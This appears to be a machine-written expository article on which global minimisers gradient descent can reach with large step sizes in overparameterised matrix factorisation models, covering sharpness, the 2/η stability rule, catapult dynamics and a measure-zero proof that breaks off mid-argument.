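# Unstable global minimisers in overparameterised factorisation models, and the minimum gradient descent reaches with large steps

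## Factorisation models and gradient descent with a fixed step

Gradient descent is the standard method for fitting the parameters of a machine-learning model. A loss function measures how far the model's output is from the target, and each update subtracts the loss's gradient, multiplied by a fixed step size η, from the parameters. Many papers call η the learning rate.

A factorisation model fits a target by a product of parameters, which may be two numbers, two matrices or a longer chain of matrices. Infinitely many sets of factors fit the target perfectly, because different factors can have the same product. These fits give identical outputs, but the loss has low curvature around some and high curvature around others. With a large step size, gradient descent can in general converge only to fits where the curvature is low enough. Much recent work on optimisation studies which fits gradient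 descent can still reach, and which of those it finds in a given run.

### Two numbers and their product

The smallest case has two parameters, a and b, and one target number y, taken here as positive:

L(a, b) = ½(ab − y)².

A global minimiser is a parameter setting with the lowest possible loss. Here that loss is zero, so the global minimisers are the points with ab = y. Plotted with a on the horizontal axis and b on the vertical axis, they form a hyperbola with one branch in the upper right quadrant and its mirror image in the lower left. For y = 1, the upper branch falls steeply near the vertical axis, passes through (1, 1) and flattens out towards the horizontal axis. The points (1, 1), (2, ½) and (100, 0.01) all fit the target exactly.

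The minimisers differ in curvature. The gradient of the loss has the components (ab − y)b and (ab − y)a, so the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, has rows (b², 2ab − y) and (2ab − y, a²). At a minimiser ab = y, so the rows become (b², ab) and (ab, a²). This matrix has eigenvalue 0 with eigenvector (a, −b), and eigenvalue a² + b² with eigenvector (b, a).

At a minimiser (a, b), the direction (a, −b) runs along the hyperbola, where the loss stays at zero, and the direction (b, a) crosses the hyperbola at right angles. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, called the sharpness, is the curvature in the second direction. It equals a² + b², the squared distance from the origin. The flattest minimisers are (√y, √y) and (−√y, −√y), where the sharpness is 2y. There is no sharpest minimiser, since a² + b² grows without limit towards either end of each branch.

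### Matrices and deep linear networks

For matrices the loss becomes

L(U, V) = ½‖UVᵀ − M‖²,

where M is the target matrix, U and V have r columns each, and the double bars with the square stand for the sum of squared entries. Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, point out the obstacle that this problem poses for the theory of gradient descent. Multiplying U by a number c and dividing V by c leaves the product unchanged, so a perfect fit can have one enormous factor and one tiny one, and a small change in the tiny factor then changes the gradient dramatically. The freedom is in fact wider than rescaling. For any invertible r × r matrix G, the pair UG and V(G⁻¹)ᵀ has the same product as U and V.

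A deep linear network extends the chain by multiplying its input by several weight matrices in turn, with no nonlinear function between them, so it can represent only what a single matrix could. Theorists use it as a test case because its loss is still non-convex and its training dynamics are still nonlinear. Wendin and Altafini (2025), in *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, show that an invertible change of basis at each hidden layer turns one perfect fit into another, provided the hidden layers are at least as wide as the output. Therefore, no minimiser is isolated, and the set of minimisers is unbounded.

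A model is overparameterised when it has more parameters than the data impose equations. With two parameters and one equation, the perfect fits form a curve. Two 10 × 10 factors of a 10 × 10 target have 200 parameters against 100 equations, so the perfect fits form a 100-dimensional surface. For linear networks with squared loss, Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar (2024), in *On the Convergence of Gradient Descent for Large Learning Rates*, prove that this set is a smooth manifold, a surface without corners or crossings. They also prove that the Hessian there has one zero eigenvalue for each dimension of the manifold and positive eigenvalues in the remaining directions. The minimisers therefore still form the floor of a valley, but the floor has many dimensions. The matrix counterpart of a² + b² is σ₁(U)² + σ₁(V)², where σ₁ is the largest singular value.

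Without the factor ½ in these losses, every second derivative doubles and every step-size threshold halves, so figures from papers that leave it out need converting before comparison.

### The 2/η rule

A fixed step size η limits the curvature at which gradient descent is stable, as a one-variable quadratic shows. The loss ½λx² has curvature λ and gradient λx. One step replaces x by x − ηλx = (1 − ηλ)x, so every step multiplies x by the same number. For λ > 0, the iterates shrink towards the minimum at zero exactly when 1 − ηλ lies between −1 and 1, which means λ < 2/η.

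Take λ = 4 and start at x = 1. The threshold step size is 2/4 = 0.5.

- With η = 0.4 the multiplier is −0.6. The iterates run 1, −0.6, 0.36, −0.216, jumping across the minimum each time but landing closer, and after ten steps x is about 0.006.
- With η = 0.5 the multiplier is −1. The iterates alternate between 1 and −1 for ever and the loss stays at 2.
- With η = 0.6 the multiplier is −1.4. The iterates run 1, −1.4, 1.96, −2.74, and after ten steps x is about 29.

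In several dimensions, the same arithmetic applies separately along each eigenvector of the Hessian. If any eigenvalue of a quadratic's Hessian exceeds 2/η, gradient descent oscillates with growing amplitude in that direction. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) notes the exception, a start with exactly no component in that direction, which has probability zero under any typical random initialisation.

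Very close to a minimiser, the factorisation loss is approximately quadratic. Each gradient descent step multiplies a small deviation from the minimiser, to first order, by the matrix I − ηH, where I is the identity and H is the Hessian at that minimiser. Along the valley floor, H has eigenvalue 0 and the multiplier is 1, so a deviation in that direction neither grows nor shrinks. Across the valley, the multiplier is 1 − η(a² + b²). A minimiser is unstable if its sharpness is above 2/η, in which case gradient descent expands small deviations in at least one direction.

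Textbooks usually treat the rule as advice to choose η small enough for the minimum in question. Chemnitz, Engel and colleagues (2026), in *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks*, argue that overparameterisation turns it into a condition on the minimiser. The step size is fixed, there is a continuum of perfect fits, and the rule determines which of them are stable.

### Sorting the hyperbola

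Let y = 1 and η = 0.5, so the limit on sharpness is 4. The table lists points on the upper branch, moving outwards from its flattest point.

| Minimiser (a, b) | Sharpness a² + b² | Multiplier across the valley at η = 0.5 | Step size above which it is unstable |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| (1.5, 0.667) | 2.69 | −0.35 | 0.74 |
| (1.932, 0.518) | 4 | −1 | 0.5 |
| (2.5, 0.4) | 6.41 | −2.2 | 0.31 |
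| (4, 0.25) | 16.06 | −7.0 | 0.12 |

Substituting b = 1/a into a² + b² ≤ 4 gives a⁴ − 4a² + 1 ≤ 0, so a² lies between 2 − √3 and 2 + √3, and positive a lies between about 0.52 and 1.93. In the plane, the minimisers at which gradient descent can settle are the points of the hyperbola inside a circle around the origin of radius √(2/η), which is 2 here. Minimisers outside the circle are unstable. At the four points where the circle crosses the hyperbola, two on each branch, the multiplier is exactly −1 and the first-order rule does not determine stability.

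A smaller step size widens the circle. At η = 0.01 its radius is about 14, and the arc of the hyperbola inside it includes very unbalanced minimisers, with a anywhere from 0.07 to 14.1. A larger step size shrinks the circle, and at η = 1 it touches the hyperbola only at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Beyond η = 1 no global minimiser lies inside the circle.

### Gradient flow as the baseline

The circle limits where a run can end. To find where it would end without that limit, we let η go to zero. The path of gradient descent then approaches a smooth curve called gradient flow, along which a changes at the rate −(ab − y)b and b at the rate −(ab − y)a. Both a² and b² therefore change at the rate −2(ab − y)ab, so a² − b² stays constant.

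This difference is the imbalance. A minimiser with zero imbalance is balanced, and for two numbers the balanced minimisers are also the flattest ones. Each path of gradient flow stays on a curve a² − b² = c, with c set by the starting point. These curves are hyperbolas too, and they cross the hyperbola of minimisers at right angles. Wendin and Altafini solve the two equations ab = y and a² − b² = c together and find a single admissible value,

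a² = ½(c + √(c² + 4y²)),

so the starting point fixes which minimiser the flow reaches. The only starts that fail are those on the line a = −b, which flow into the origin, a saddle point of the loss. The sharpness at the endpoint also depends on c alone: it is √(c² + 4y²), since (a² + b²)² = (a² − b²)² + 4a²b².

Gradient flow that starts near the origin has small imbalance and ends close to the flattest minimiser. With y = 1, it goes from (0.1, 0.3) to about (0.98, 1.02). It can also converge to a sharp minimiser if it starts near one. From (2.5, 0.41), where ab is already close to 1, it moves only to (2.498, 0.400), where the sharpness is 6.4.

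For matrices, the conserved quantity is the imbalance UᵀU − VᵀV, and in a deep linear network each pair of neighbouring layers has its own version. Du and colleagues proved this conservation law for any two consecutive layers with no nonlinearity between them, whatever the rest of the network contains. With 10 × 10 factors, the imbalance gives 55 conserved numbers, but the surface of minimisers has 100 dimensions. So, unlike in the case of two numbers, the imbalance alone does not identify the endpoint. According to *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow* (2023), no other independent quantity stays fixed along every gradient flow of such a model. The starting point still determines the endpoint, because the flow is deterministic.

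### What a finite step changes

With a positive step size the law fails by an amount that one can write down exactly. Expanding the squares of the updated parameters gives

new a² − b² = (old a² − b²) × (1 − η²(ab − y)²).

*Product-Stability* (Gan, 2026) uses a form of this identity that covers other losses of the product ab to prove convergence for some runs that start near a minimiser slightly too sharp for the step size. When η and the error ab − y are both small, the last factor is close to 1 and gradient descent closely follows gradient flow. The factor moves away from 1 when the error is large compared with 1/η, and errors become large near an unstable minimiser.

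Chemnitz and colleagues illustrate this with a run at η = 0.5 from (2.5, 0.41), the start that gradient flow barely moves. The nearest minimisers have sharpness around 6.4, well above 2/η = 4. The error ab − 1 starts at 0.025 and then takes the values −0.055, 0.12, −0.27, 0.58, −1.23 and 2.05, so the loss rises from 0.0003 to about 2.1 in six steps. By then the imbalance has begun to shrink quickly, as the identity implies. The next two steps take the iterate very close to the origin, and from there it converges to a nearly balanced minimiser close to (−1, −1), on the opposite branch.

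A run is called a catapult when the loss first rises as the iterate leaves a sharp region, then falls to zero in a flatter one. The term comes from *The large learning rate phase of deep learning* (Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues, 2020), which analysed a wide two-layer linear network. In that model, a catapult happens when η is between 2/λ₀ and 4/λ₀, where λ₀ is the initial curvature, and the loss diverges when η is above that range.

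Neural networks show a related pattern when every update uses the full training set. The sharpness tends to rise to about 2/η and then hover there, while the loss fluctuates but falls in the long run. Researchers call this the edge of stability. Cohen and colleagues show it in an image-classification network trained at η = 0.01, whose sharpness reached the threshold of 200 after about 2,900 steps. They compare the process with only one unstable direction to a series of catapults.

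Liang and Montúfar (2025), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes*, define the basin of a point as the set of starting points from which gradient descent converges to it. Under gradient flow, the basin of each minimiser on the hyperbola is the connected piece of a curve a² − b² = c that passes through that minimiser. This piece has zero area, or measure zero, so a starting point drawn from any probability density on the plane lands on it with probability zero.

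A single minimiser on a continuum therefore generally has a basin of zero area, however flat the minimiser is, so it is more useful to compare stretches of the hyperbola. The basins of all the minimisers in a short stretch inside the circle have positive combined area. For a stretch outside the circle, the combined area is zero, except at a few step sizes.

The convergence region at a given step size η is the union of the basins of all global minimisers. The critical step size for a given starting point is the largest step size at which gradient descent converges to some global minimiser. For the quadratic ½λx², it is 2/λ from every starting point except zero. For a factorisation model, it depends on the starting point, and the curvature of the nearest minimiser can predict it poorly. For the start (2.5, 0.41), that curvature gives an estimated limit of about 0.31, but the run with step size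 0.5 converged.

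## Which global minimisers are unstable

For two numbers, the sharpness a² + b² separates stable from unstable minimisers. Applying the same test to matrices requires a formula for the sharpness at any perfect fit. Mulayoff and Michaeli (2020), in *Unique Properties of Flat Minima in Deep Networks*, found the lowest sharpness a perfect fit can have, but judged a closed formula for other fits intractable. Kamber and Parhi (2025) derived one in *Sharpness of Minima in Deep Matrix Factorization*. Both papers omit the factor ½ from the loss, so the figures below are converted to include it.

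### Two matrices

Suppose U and V fit M exactly, so UVᵀ = M. Moving them to U + tP and V + tQ, with ‖P‖² + ‖Q‖² = 1, gives the error t(PVᵀ + UQᵀ) + t²PQᵀ. The loss is therefore ½t²‖PVᵀ + UQᵀ‖² plus terms of order t³, so its curvature in the direction (P, Q) is ‖PVᵀ + UQᵀ‖². The sharpness is the largest curvature over all directions.

An upper bound comes from two standard inequalities. The norm of PVᵀ is at most σ₁(V)‖P‖, and the norm of UQᵀ is at most σ₁(U)‖Q‖. The triangle inequality and then the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality give

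‖PVᵀ + UQᵀ‖² ≤ (σ₁(V)‖P‖ + σ₁(U)‖Q‖)² ≤ σ₁(U)² + σ₁(V)².

Some direction reaches the bound. Let u and p be the left and right singular vectors for the largest singular value of U, and v and q those for V. Take P proportional to σ₁(V)uqᵀ and Q proportional to σ₁(U)vpᵀ. Both terms are then positive multiples of the same matrix uvᵀ, so they add up with no cancellation. Hence the sharpness at any perfect fit is

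σ₁(U)² + σ₁(V)².

The Hessian's nonzero eigenvalues are the sums σᵢ(U)² + σⱼ(V)², one for each pair of a row i and a column j of M. A minimiser therefore has one unstable direction for each pair whose sum exceeds 2/η.

To find the least sharpness, write σ₁ without an argument for the largest singular value of M. The largest singular value of a product is at most the product of the largest singular values, so σ₁ ≤ σ₁(U)σ₁(V). Since x² + y² ≥ 2xy for any two numbers,

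σ₁(U)² + σ₁(V)² ≥ 2σ₁(U)σ₁(V) ≥ 2σ₁.

Both inequalities become equalities exactly when σ₁(U) = σ₁(V) = √σ₁. The factors U = A√S and V = B√S satisfy this condition, where M = ASBᵀ is the singular value decomposition. The flattest minimisers therefore have sharpness 2σ₁, which exceeds the stability limit 2/η when η > 1/σ₁. **When η exceeds 1/σ₁, every global minimiser is unstable.** This result requires a perfect fit to exist, but it does not depend on the number of columns r, the size of M or its other singular values. For example, the 1000 × 1000 identity matrix has the same threshold as the number 1. For a scalar target y, Liang and Montúfar prove that when η|y| > 1, gradient descent converges to a minimiser only from a set of starting points of measure zero.

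When the step size η is below the threshold, only some minimisers are stable. For M = diag(4, 1), the threshold is 0.25, and the rescaled fits U = diag(2c, c) and V = diag(2/c, 1/c) have sharpness 4(c² + 1/c²). At η = 0.2, stability requires sharpness below 2/η = 10, so the stable fits in this family have c between about 0.71 and 1.41. At c = 2, the four nonzero Hessian eigenvalues are 17, 16.25, 5 and 4.25. The first two exceed 10, so gradient descent moves away from the minimiser along the two corresponding directions.

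For two factors, no singular value of either factor can exceed √(2/η) at a stable minimiser, so the stable minimisers form a bounded set at every step size η. The set of all global minimisers is unbounded, so most of it by volume is unstable, however small the step size. Small steps still usually converge because the unstable minimisers lie far from any ordinary starting point.

Mulayoff and Michaeli show that plotting the loss along the straight line between two minimisers, a common way to compare their sharpness, fails even when the model is a product of two numbers. In that case, the curvature along the line is always the same at both ends. With y = 1, the minimisers (1, 1) and (4, ¼) have sharpness 2 and 16.06, but both have curvature 0.53 along the line between them.

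### Longer chains

Suppose the model is a product of L factors, W_L⋯W₁, with loss ½‖W_L⋯W₁ − M‖². For each layer i, let Aᵢ be the product of the factors after it and Bᵢ the product of those before it, where an empty product is the identity. Adding a small matrix Pᵢ to Wᵢ changes the output by AᵢPᵢBᵢ to first order. At a perfect fit, the curvature in the direction (P₁, …, P_L) is therefore ‖ΣAᵢPᵢBᵢ‖².

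Kamber and Parhi turn this into an exact formula for every perfect fit. The sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of the linear map

Z ↦ Σᵢ AᵢAᵢᵀ Z BᵢᵀBᵢ,

where Z is a matrix of the same shape as M. The derivation uses a standard fact about eigenvalues. If K is the matrix that takes a change in the parameters to the resulting change in the output, the Hessian at a perfect fit is KᵀK. The matrix KKᵀ has the same nonzero eigenvalues and is much smaller. In one of their experiments, three factors with 1,000 entries in total multiply to a 10 × 20 matrix. The Hessian there is 1000 × 1000, while KKᵀ is 200 × 200.

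Mulayoff and Michaeli had already replaced the Hessian with this smaller matrix, so the disagreement over tractability is partly about what counts as a closed form. For a general chain, one still has to compute an eigenvalue numerically. When L = 2, the map is Z ↦ W₂W₂ᵀZ + ZW₁ᵀW₁ and the sharpness is σ₁(W₁)² + σ₁(W₂)². When the target is a single number and the intermediate factors are matrices, the sharpness is the sum over layers of σ₁(Aᵢ)²σ₁(Bᵢ)². If all the factors are numbers w₁, …, w_L with product y, this sum equals y²(1/w₁² + … + 1/w_L²). For y = 1, the factors (4, ½, ½) have sharpness 8.06, compared with 3 for (1, 1, 1).

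Mulayoff and Michaeli proved that the least sharpness at depth L is

Lσ₁^(2−2/L).

*Dynamics of Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Near a Manifold* (MacDonald and Vidal, 2026) gives a short proof that follows one input through the chain. Let v and u be the right and left singular vectors of M for σ₁, so that Mv = σ₁u.

1. Feed v into the chain and let n_l be the length of the vector after layer l. Then n₀ = 1 and n_L = σ₁.
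2. Put Z = uvᵀ into the formula for the sharpness. This gives a lower bound, the sum over layers of ‖A_lᵀu‖² n_{l−1}².
3. The inner product of A_lᵀu with the signal after layer l is uᵀMv = σ₁, whichever layer one picks. By Cauchy–Schwarz, ‖A_lᵀu‖ is at least σ₁/n_l.
4. The sharpness is therefore at least σ₁² times the sum of the squared ratios (n_{l−1}/n_l)². The L ratios multiply to 1/σ₁, so by the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means the sum is at least Lσ₁^(−2/L).

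Equality, which a flattest chain attains, requires every layer to amplify the strongest signal, v, by the same factor, σ₁^(1/L). Mulayoff and Michaeli also show that, up to layer k, no other signal in such a chain grows by more than √L times the factor σ₁^(k/L) by which v grows.

All global minimisers are unstable when η exceeds 2/(Lσ₁^(2−2/L)), which is 1/σ₁ at L = 2. The table gives this threshold for a large and a small target.

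| Depth L | Least sharpness, σ₁ = 4 | Threshold for η | Least sharpness, σ₁ = 0.1 | Threshold for η |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 10 |
| 3 | 19.0 | 0.105 | 0.139 | 14.4 |
| 4 | 32 | 0.0625 | 0.126 | 15.8 |
| 10 | 121 | 0.0165 | 0.158 | 12.6 |
| 20 | 279 | 0.0072 | 0.252 | 7.9 |

Mulayoff and Michaeli conclude that deeper networks need smaller steps, because the least sharpness grows roughly in proportion to L. This conclusion holds at every depth if σ₁ is at least 1. If σ₁ is less than 1, the least sharpness falls with depth until L ≈ 2 ln(1/σ₁), which is about 4.6 for σ₁ = 0.1, and then rises. Up to that depth, adding layers permits larger steps.

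The same figures apply to a deep linear network trained on data if the inputs are white, meaning that the average of xxᵀ over the inputs x is the identity matrix. For other data, the curvature also depends on the input statistics, and Mulayoff and Michaeli have only a conjecture about the minimum sharpness.

### Flattest, balanced and smallest

For two numbers, the flattest, the balanced and the smallest minimisers (those closest to the origin) are the same. For two matrices, the balanced and smallest minimisers are still the same. Suppose that (U, V) has the least ‖U‖² + ‖V‖² among all perfect fits. Replacing U by U(I + εG) and V by V times the inverse transpose of I + εG leaves the product unchanged and, to first order, changes the sum of squares by 2ε times the trace of (UᵀU − VᵀV)G. At a minimum this change is zero for every G, so UᵀU = VᵀV and the fit is balanced.

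Conversely, a balanced fit satisfies MMᵀ = UVᵀVUᵀ = (UUᵀ)², so the singular values of both U and V are the square roots of those of M. Every balanced fit therefore has the same sum of squares, twice the sum of the singular values of M, which must be the minimum. Since σ₁(U) = σ₁(V) = √σ₁, balanced fits are also flattest.

A flattest fit need not be balanced, however. For M = diag(4, 1), take

U = diag(2, t), V = diag(2, 1/t).

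The product is M for every nonzero t. For t between ½ and 2, both t and 1/t are at most 2, so the largest singular value of each factor is 2 and the sharpness is 8, the least possible. The imbalance UᵀU − VᵀV is diag(0, t² − 1/t²), which is zero in this range only at t = 1. The sum of the squared entries of both factors is 8 + t² + 1/t², which rises from 10 at t = 1 to 12.25 at t = 2. The second diagonal entry starts to raise the sharpness when t exceeds 2, and the sharpness reaches 13 at t = 3.

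The sharpness depends only on the largest singular value of each factor. Any smaller singular value of M can therefore be split unevenly between the factors without raising the sharpness, as long as neither share exceeds √σ₁. At η = 0.24, just below the threshold of 0.25, every t from ½ to 2 in the example still gives a stable minimiser. Even with a large step, then, stability alone does not force the factors to be fully balanced. If large-step training does end at balanced factors, the cause must lie in the path to the minimiser.

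Kamber and Parhi show that a flattest minimiser need not be balanced. For M = diag(11, 2, 1), the factors with diagonals (√11, ⅔, 1) and (√11, 3, 1) together reach the minimum sharpness of 22, but their sums of squares are 12.4 and 21. Kamber and Parhi present this example as a correction to a proof in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Matrix Factorization Beyond the Edge of Stability* (Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) that treats flattest and balanced minimisers as the same. They also report that Ding and colleagues (2024) proved that the flattest, balanced and smallest fits are the same at depth 2 when flatness is measured by a scaled trace of the Hessian instead of by sharpness.

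If the target y is a scalar, modelled as the inner product of two vectors, each factor has a single singular value, its length. Liang and Montúfar note that the sharpness of a perfect fit in this model equals its squared norm, so the flattest fit is also the smallest and the balanced one. Many papers on large steps study this model, but the flattest fit need not have these properties for matrices, so its results on flatness carry over only with care.

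Mulayoff and Michaeli proved that a perfect fit with L factors is flattest if the largest singular value of every factor is σ₁^(1/L). This condition is also necessary for two factors, but not for three. Kamber and Parhi show this with a counterexample that the AI model Claude Fable 5 suggested, in which M = diag(1, 0.1) is factored into W₃ = diag(1, ½), W₂ = diag(1, 2/11) and W₁ = diag(1, 11/10). Its sharpness is 3, the minimum for σ₁ = 1 at this depth, yet W₁ has a singular value of 1.1. The first layer can amplify the weaker signal more than the strong one because the next layer shrinks it, and the largest curvature involving the weaker signal is 2.25, below the sharpness of 3.

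### The shape of the flattest set

If all L factors are numbers, there are 2^(L−1) flattest minimisers, and they are isolated points. Every factor must have absolute value |y|^(1/L), and the signs can vary as long as the product has the same sign as y. For matrices, the flattest minimisers form a continuum.

According to Kamber and Parhi, the paper by Ghosh and colleagues gives the entire Hessian spectrum at balanced minimisers of any depth and proves that their sharpness is the least possible. At depth 2 the spectrum follows from the sums above, since a balanced fit has curvatures σᵢ + σⱼ, where σᵢ and σⱼ are singular values of M. For diag(4, 1) these are 8, 5, 5 and 2. Josz (2025), in *On the Geometry of Flat Minima*, proved for two matrices that a minimiser with the least sharpness among nearby minimisers has the least sharpness of all minimisers.

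MacDonald and Vidal describe the set of flattest minimisers, assuming that M has full rank, that its largest singular value is strictly larger than the next, and that no layer is narrower than the output. In a flattest minimiser, the strongest signal travels through each hidden layer along one direction, which may be any unit vector in that layer. The possible choices of these directions form a product of spheres, one for each hidden layer. For each choice, the remaining parts of the factors must fit the rest of M, with σ₁ removed, and must not create a curvature as large as the top one. The flattest set is therefore a fibre bundle, with a copy of this smaller factorisation problem's solutions, or an open part of them, attached to each point of the product of spheres.

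For M = diag(4, 1) and 2 × 2 factors, the flattest minimisers are the pairs in which U has rows 2o and to′, and V has rows 2o and o′/t. Here o is a unit vector in the plane, o′ is o turned by a right angle, and |t| lies between ½ and 2. Since o ranges over a circle and t over two intervals, these minimisers form two bands, one for positive and one for negative t. The balanced minimisers are the circles t = 1 and t = −1 inside the bands. The model has eight parameters, and the perfect fits form a four-dimensional surface. The flattest minimisers form a two-dimensional subset of that surface, and the balanced ones a one-dimensional subset of the flattest.

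MacDonald and Vidal leave out the edges of the bands, |t| = 2 and |t| = ½, where the top curvature, 8, occurs twice and the sharpness is not smooth. They prove that, away from the edges, the sharpness grows quadratically with distance from the flattest set in every direction that leaves it within the set of global minimisers. In the direction that shifts size from one factor to another along the strongest singular direction, the second derivative of the sharpness is 4σ₁^(2−4/L), which is 4 for two matrices. A global minimiser at a small distance s from a band in that direction therefore has sharpness of about 8 + 2s².

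### Escape from an unstable minimiser

The classification rests on a first-order argument, and Kamber and Parhi tested it by running gradient descent from points very close to a global minimiser. They drew the entries of all factors from a standard normal distribution and defined the target as the product of these factors, so the factors are a global minimiser and the formula gives its sharpness λ. They started each run at a distance between 10⁻¹⁵ and 10⁻⁹ from this minimiser, in the direction of largest curvature, and used step sizes on both sides of 2/λ.

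The settings were as follows.

- Depth 2, with a 10 × 20 target and 30 columns in each factor, from distances 10⁻¹⁵ and 10⁻⁹.
- Depth 2, with a 25 × 20 target and again 30 columns, from distance 10⁻⁹.
- Depth 3, with a 10 × 20 target and hidden layers of width 20, from distance 10⁻¹².
- Depth 4, with a scalar target and 85 parameters, from distance 10⁻¹².
- Depth 20, with a scalar target and 2,421 parameters, from distance 10⁻⁹.

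For step sizes up to 2/λ, the runs converged. For larger ones, the iterates oscillated along the top eigenvector and moved away from the minimiser to many times their starting distance. The training error rose in a catapult, then fell as the run converged to a different minimiser, except at very large step sizes. Earlier experiments had shown such escapes only in simpler models, such as the product of two numbers. Each setting uses one randomly drawn minimiser, so the runs confirm the threshold at only a few points and give no statistics, though the threshold is already proved for the linearised dynamics.

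The starting direction matters more below the threshold than above it, where gradient descent would escape if started in almost any direction. Below the threshold, a random direction has a component along the valley floor that never decays, so the run would settle at a neighbouring minimiser. Starting along the top eigenvector avoids this, but at a distance of 10⁻¹⁵ the direction is only loosely controlled, because double-precision rounding errors are about as large as the displacement.

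Since each step enlarges the deviation by the factor ηλ − 1, a start at distance δ reaches a distance of order one after about

ln(1/δ) / ln(ηλ − 1)

steps. A step size 5 per cent above the threshold gives ηλ = 2.1 and a growth factor of 1.1. From δ = 10⁻¹², the escape then takes about 290 steps. The starting distance matters little, because it enters only through its logarithm: 10⁻⁹ gives about 217 steps and 10⁻¹⁵ about 362. The margin above the threshold matters much more. From 10⁻¹², a step size half a per cent above it needs about 2,800 steps, and one 50 per cent above it needs 40.

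Gradient descent that starts very close to an unstable minimiser can appear to have converged for many steps before it moves away. For example, the minimiser (2, ½) of the two-number problem with y = 1 has sharpness 4.25. If the step size is 5 per cent over the stability threshold (η ≈ 0.494) and the run starts 10⁻¹² away along the top eigenvector, the loss begins near 2 × 10⁻²⁴ and stays below 10⁻⁸ for about 190 steps. A program that stops when the loss is below 10⁻⁸ would report this unstable minimiser as its answer.

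The formula for the waiting time holds only while the deviation is small enough for the quadratic approximation. If the sharpness is just above the stability threshold, the deviation can stop growing early, because a short move along the valley of minimisers may be enough to bring gradient descent near a stable one. In this example the sharpness only has to fall from 4.25 to 4.05, which it does at about (1.945, 0.514), 0.06 from the unstable minimiser.

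## Why almost no starting point converges to an unstable minimiser

In the experiments just described, gradient descent started next to an unstable minimiser and moved away. Distant starting points might still converge to it. For some losses, one long step takes a whole region of parameter space exactly onto an unstable minimiser, where the gradient is zero and gradient descent stops. The following theorem rules this out for factorisation models.

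Suppose the model is a product of two or more matrices and can fit the target M exactly. For any fixed step size η > 0, the starting points from which gradient descent converges to an unstable global minimiser form a set of measure zero.

One gradient descent update maps the full parameter vector θ to g(θ) = θ − η∇L(θ). The orbit of a starting point θ is the sequence θ, g(θ), g(g(θ)), …. The fixed points of g are the points where the gradient is zero. The Jacobian of g, its matrix of first derivatives, is I − ηH(θ), and at an unstable minimiser it has at least one eigenvalue below −1.

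### Orbits that stay near an unstable minimiser

The Hessian at an unstable minimiser p is symmetric, so the parameter space splits into two perpendicular subspaces, one containing the expanding directions, where |1 − ηλ| > 1, and the other containing the remaining directions, where |1 − ηλ| ≤ 1. If the loss were exactly quadratic, an orbit could stay near p only if its initial deviation from p had no component in the expanding directions. Such deviations form a subspace with fewer dimensions than the whole space, so they have zero volume.

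The true loss is only approximately quadratic, so this subspace becomes a curved surface. Its dimension stays the same because two orbits that differ mainly in the expanding directions must separate.

1. Let μ > 1 be the smallest absolute value of an expanding multiplier. Since the Jacobian is continuous, p has a ball B around it in which one update acts on the difference d between two points almost as the matrix I − ηH(p) does. The error is at most ε‖d‖, and a small enough ball makes ε at most (μ − 1)/4.
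2. Take two different points in B, and suppose that the expanding part of d, with length u, is at least as long as the remaining part. Then ‖d‖ is at most 2u. After one update the expanding part has length at least (μ − 2ε)u, and the remaining part has length at most (1 + 2ε)u.
3. By the choice of ε, the expanding part is still at least as long as the remaining part, and it has grown by a factor of at least (μ + 1)/2. The same argument applies at the next update, so the difference keeps growing until one of the orbits leaves B.
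4. Two different points whose orbits both stay in B for ever must therefore differ more in the remaining directions than in the expanding ones. In particular, they cannot have the same coordinates in the remaining directions.

The trapped set of p is the set of all points whose orbits stay in B forever. By the last step, it is part of the graph of a function over the remaining directions, with slope at most 1. Such a graph has zero volume, just as a smooth curve in the plane has zero area.

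This step uses a standard result, the centre-stable manifold theorem, which provides a smooth surface through p that contains the trapped set. The surface has one dimension for each stable direction, where the multiplier is smaller than 1 in absolute value, and one for each centre direction, where it equals 1 in absolute value.

For a product of two numbers, the only remaining direction runs along the valley. The minimisers close to p are fixed points, so they belong to the trapped set. The trapped set has at most one point at each position along the valley, and the minimisers already supply one at each, so it contains no other points. Gradient descent can therefore converge to an unstable minimiser on the hyperbola only by landing exactly on it after finitely many steps.

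With matrices, a run can also approach an unstable minimiser gradually. One example is M = diag(4, 1) with factors diag(4, 2) and diag(1, ½), where the nonzero curvatures are 17, 16.25, 5 and 4.25. At η = 0.2 the multipliers are −2.4, −2.25, 0 and 0.15, and four more equal 1. Two of the eight directions expand, so the trapped set has at most six dimensions. Within it, deviations from the minimiser can shrink.

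### A countable cover

Any orbit that converges to p eventually enters B and stays there, so one of its points lies in the trapped set of p. This argument covers a single minimiser, but the unstable minimisers form a continuum, and a union of uncountably many null sets need not be null. Under gradient flow on the two-number problem, for example, each minimiser's basin has zero area, but together the basins fill the plane apart from the line a = −b.

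The trapped set of p contains every orbit that stays in B, including orbits that converge to some other minimiser in B. One ball therefore deals with all the unstable minimisers inside it, and by Lindelöf's lemma countably many balls are enough to cover them all. Each unstable minimiser lies in a smaller ball that fits inside its ball B and has a rational radius and a centre with rational coordinates. There are only countably many such smaller balls. For each one used, we keep a single ball B that contains it, and the resulting list B₁, B₂, … covers all the unstable minimisers.

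A countable union of null sets is null because, for any δ > 0, one can enclose the first set in boxes of total volume δ/2, the second in boxes of total volume δ/4, and so on, for a total of at most δ. So the union N of the trapped sets for B₁, B₂, … has measure zero. Panageas and Piliouras (2016) introduced the covering step for saddle points in *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers*. Earlier work had left open whether the result required the saddle points to be isolated.

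### Tracing the null set back to the start

Suppose a run from θ₀ converges to an unstable minimiser. That minimiser lies in some ball Bᵢ, and from some step k onwards the run stays in Bᵢ. Its k-th iterate is then in N, so θ₀ belongs to the k-fold preimage of N, the set of points that k updates carry into N. All the starts in question therefore lie in the countable union

N ∪ g⁻¹(N) ∪ g⁻²(N) ∪ …

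We still have to show that each of these preimages has measure zero. This is not true for every map. For the loss ½x² with η = 1, one update sends every number to 0, so the preimage of the single point 0 is the whole line.

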